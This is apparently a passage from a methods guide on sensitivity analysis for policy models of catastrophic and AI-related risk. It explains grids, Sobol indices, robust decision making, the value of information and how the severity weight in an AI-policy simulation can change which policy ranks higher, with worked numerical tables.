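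*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates companies that learn to stay just inside machine-readable regulations. The main comparisons use 30 matched seeds each. A further test changes seven inputs together in 96 combinations, with three seeds for each. The inputs are just as invented as those of the insurance study, but the design can reveal interactions between them and gives a better idea of how much of the result comes from chance.

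### Grids

A grid runs the model at every combination of a few chosen values. Take a rule that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and three values each for ρ (1%, 3% and 7%), for the delay (10, 50 and 100 years) and for L (20, 100 and 1,000). The rule is worth adopting in 11 of the 27 combinations. The next table is more useful than that count, because it gives the smallest L, in years' consumption, at which the rule pays:

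| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 50 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 65 | 108 |
| 3% | 52 | 174 | 780 |
| 7% | 75 | 1,236 | 40,933 |

Growiec and Prettner's grid shows a similar interaction. The discount rate changed their answer a great deal at γ = 1.5 but not at all at γ = 2.

A grid can miss what happens between its points. This one has no values of L between 20 and 100, and all three break-even values for a harm ten years away lie in that range. The number of combinations in which the rule passes also depends on which points the modeller picks. It would fall from 11 to 8 if the middle value of L were 50 instead of 100. Grids also quickly become too large for models with many inputs, so Commey used a space-filling design instead.

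### Sharing out the variance

With enough runs spread over the whole range, a modeller can calculate how much of the variation in the result comes from each input. The usual measure is a Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input x and a result y, it is

S = Var(E[y | x]) ÷ Var(y)

To calculate the numerator, the modeller fixes x at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and measures how much that average varies as x changes. Saltelli and colleagues interpret the index as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of x. If the indices of all inputs sum to less than 100%, interactions between inputs account for the rest of the variance.

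In the small model, suppose that ρ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% to 7%, and that L lies between 20 and 1,000 with every doubling equally likely. The logarithm of the break-even cut in risk then has these indices:

| Delay before the harm | L | ρ | Delay | Interaction of ρ and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98% | 2% | – | – |
| 100 years | 30% | 70% | – | – |
| Anywhere from 10 to 100 years | 37% | 25% | 31% | 6% |

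These figures depend on how L is sampled and whether the break-even is logged. Sampling L uniformly between 20 and 1,000, instead of uniformly on a log scale, lowers its share in the bottom row from 37% to 24% and moves it from the most important input to the least. Using the break-even itself instead of its logarithm raises the share for interactions from 6% to about 70%. A few cases with a high discount rate, a distant harm and a small loss then dominate the variance. Some of these cases have thresholds above 100%, which no rule could reach.

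The indices also measure how much each input contributes to the variance in net value, and the ranking may depend on different inputs. If the cost of a rule and the loss from a catastrophe both grow with the economy, uncertainty about the size of the economy could produce most of that variance without ever changing which policy is better. A modeller who cares about the ranking should calculate the indices for the difference in welfare between two policies, or for an output that is 1 when a given policy is better and 0 when it is worse.

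### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend robust decision making for futures that are hard to predict. Planners start with a proposed policy, run it through a very large number of possible futures, and look for what the failures have in common, rather than agreeing on a forecast and choosing the best policy for it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that searching for better predictions can even do harm on a problem like climate change.

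*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes scenario discovery, which uses statistical learning to find the conditions under which a policy performs badly. Planners can then change the policy and test it again. They also compare policies on each goal separately instead of merging the goals into one number.

The 27-point grid is small enough to find the conditions under which the rule fails by hand. The rule fails in 16 cases, including all nine with L = 20. Another four failures have a larger loss, a delay of at least 50 years and a discount rate of 7%. These two sets of conditions cover 13 of the 16 failures and include no successes. They are easier to discuss than a list of indices because people can argue about whether a catastrophe with a loss of only 20 years' consumption is the case to plan for.

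Halving the rule's cost without changing its effect on risk would raise the number of successes from 11 to 14, but none of the new successes would have L = 20. A rule meant for catastrophes of that size would have to reduce the risk by more.

The modeller still has to choose the ranges and decide what counts as failure. Planners often measure failure by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best alternative in the same future. In the small model, adopting the rule when it isn't needed wastes at most 0.038 years' consumption, while rejecting it when it would have helped loses up to 0.87 years' consumption. A planner who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible therefore adopts the rule. But the 0.87 figure comes entirely from the top of the range for L, and if that range ended at 80 instead of 1,000, the same planner would reject the rule. The method avoids assigning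 probabilities to futures, but its result can depend on the most extreme future, even if hardly anyone believes in it.

### The value of learning an input first

A regulator who can pay for research before deciding needs to know which input to study. The value of learning an input is the expected welfare from deciding after learning it, minus the expected welfare from deciding now.

Suppose the harm is ten years away, the rule again lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and four cases are equally likely. The net value of the rule, in years' consumption, is:

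| | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1% | −0.022 | 0.051 |
| ρ = 7% | −0.027 | 0.012 |

The average is 0.0036, so a regulator who has to decide now should adopt the rule. A regulator who first learned L would adopt it only at L = 100, which raises the average to 0.0158. Learning L is worth the difference, 0.012 years' consumption, or about four and a half days'. A regulator who learned ρ instead would adopt the rule at 1% and reject it at 7%, which is worth less than a day and a half's consumption. Once L is known, learning ρ is worth nothing, because the regulator would adopt the rule at L = 100 and reject it at L = 20 whichever discount rate is right.

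This test and the Sobol indices can lead to different conclusions. If the harm were ten years away, a rule that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worth adopting at every value of ρ from 1% to 7% and of L from 20 to 1,000. L would still account for 98% of the variance in the break-even, but learning its value could not change the decision.

The calculation needs probabilities, which robust decision making is meant to avoid. It also assumes that research can supply the answer. Surveys can show what discount rate people use, but no measurement can establish how much weight future people deserve, and for extinction, L also depends on that weight. Research also takes time. In the example, waiting to learn L would be a mistake if the delay reduced the rule's effect on the risk by more than about 35%.

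### Weights for severity and magnitude

Some of the most important inputs are value judgements that look like technical settings. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) searches for good combinations of policies against three harms from AI in the news media, including political manipulation. Members of the public suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone, which makes about two billion possible combinations.

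For each combination it tries, the simulation has a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the measures were law. The model then rates each story from 1 to 5 for severity (how bad the harm is) and magnitude (how many people it affects). The reduction in harm is

M = w × (cut in severity) + (1 − w) × (cut in magnitude)

with w = 0.65. A combination's total score adds public support to M and subtracts cost, with a separate weight on each of the three parts.

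Barnett and colleagues justify the 0.65 weight on severity only as consistent with other work that puts severity above magnitude. One of the works they cite is their own earlier paper, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), which gave severity a weight of 0.4 and three other qualities, including magnitude, 0.2 each. Counting only severity and magnitude, severity gets two thirds of the weight. The earlier paper's reason for the choice is that people regard severity as crucial when deciding which risks to reduce. Neither paper estimated the weight from data, although both had ratings from members of the public, who could also have been asked how they would trade one quality against the other.

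The 2026 paper tries seven sets of weights for harm, cost and public support. The average number of measures ranges from one when all three count equally to eleven when only harm counts. But w stays at 0.65 throughout, and the paper leaves varying it to future work.

In an invented example, policy A cuts severity by 1.0 points and magnitude by 0.2, while policy B cuts severity by 0.6 and magnitude by 1.0. A is better by 0.4 on severity, and B is better by 0.8 on magnitude. If severity has weight w and magnitude has weight 1 − w, the policies tie when 0.4w = 0.8(1 − w), or w = 2/3, and A ranks higher only if w is above that.

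| Weight on severity | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | B |
| 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.733 | Tie |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.68 | A |

Policy B scores 0.02 points higher than the other policy on a five-point scale with the weight from the 2026 paper, but the two tie exactly with the weights from the 2025 paper.

The example leaves out a step that also affects the weights. Before adding the scores, Barnett and colleagues rescale each one by its standard deviation across 1,000 random combinations of measures. If the standard deviation of magnitude scores were more than about 8% larger than that of severity scores, rescaling would shrink B's advantage enough for A to win at w = 0.65. They rescale separately for each of the three harms, so a weight of 0.65 can also mean a different trade-off for each harm.

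The published averages suggest that w matters less in practice than in the example. The paper gives the average cut in severity and in magnitude for each of the seven sets of weights. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs of results, one result is better on both measures, so no value of w could reverse their order. The remaining pair compares the policies chosen when only harm counted with those chosen when cost was ignored, and their order flips at w = 0.5. But these are averages over all three harms, and the search might have chosen different policy measures with another w.

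### What to report

For each input, a modeller should state the baseline, the range, the source and the break-even value. The break-even value is more useful to readers than an assurance that the result is robust. For example, if a rule lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the harm is ten years away and ρ is 2%, the break-even value of L is 48, so a reader who thinks L is 60 can conclude that the rule has a net benefit. When inputs interact, one break-even value isn't enough, and a small table like the one for the grid works better. The modeller should also state which inputs move together. If L stands for extinction, for instance, it has to be recalculated whenever ρ changes.

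Researchers should publish every run, with the welfare of each policy in it. Readers can then apply other probabilities or look for the conditions in which a policy loses, which they can't do with only the share of runs each policy won. If the model combines several scores, readers also need each score before weighting and any averages and standard deviations used to rescale it. With these, anyone could rescore Barnett and colleagues' combinations at a different w in minutes, whereas a single new search took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180.

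When a simulation involves chance, modellers need to run the baseline and every check on the same set of seeds and report the result for each seed. Yuan and colleagues report the baseline gain in AI use separately for each of their three seeds, so readers can see that the gap between seeds is nearly as large as the gap between their fourteen checks. They also list the settings they never changed, so the next modeller knows where to start.
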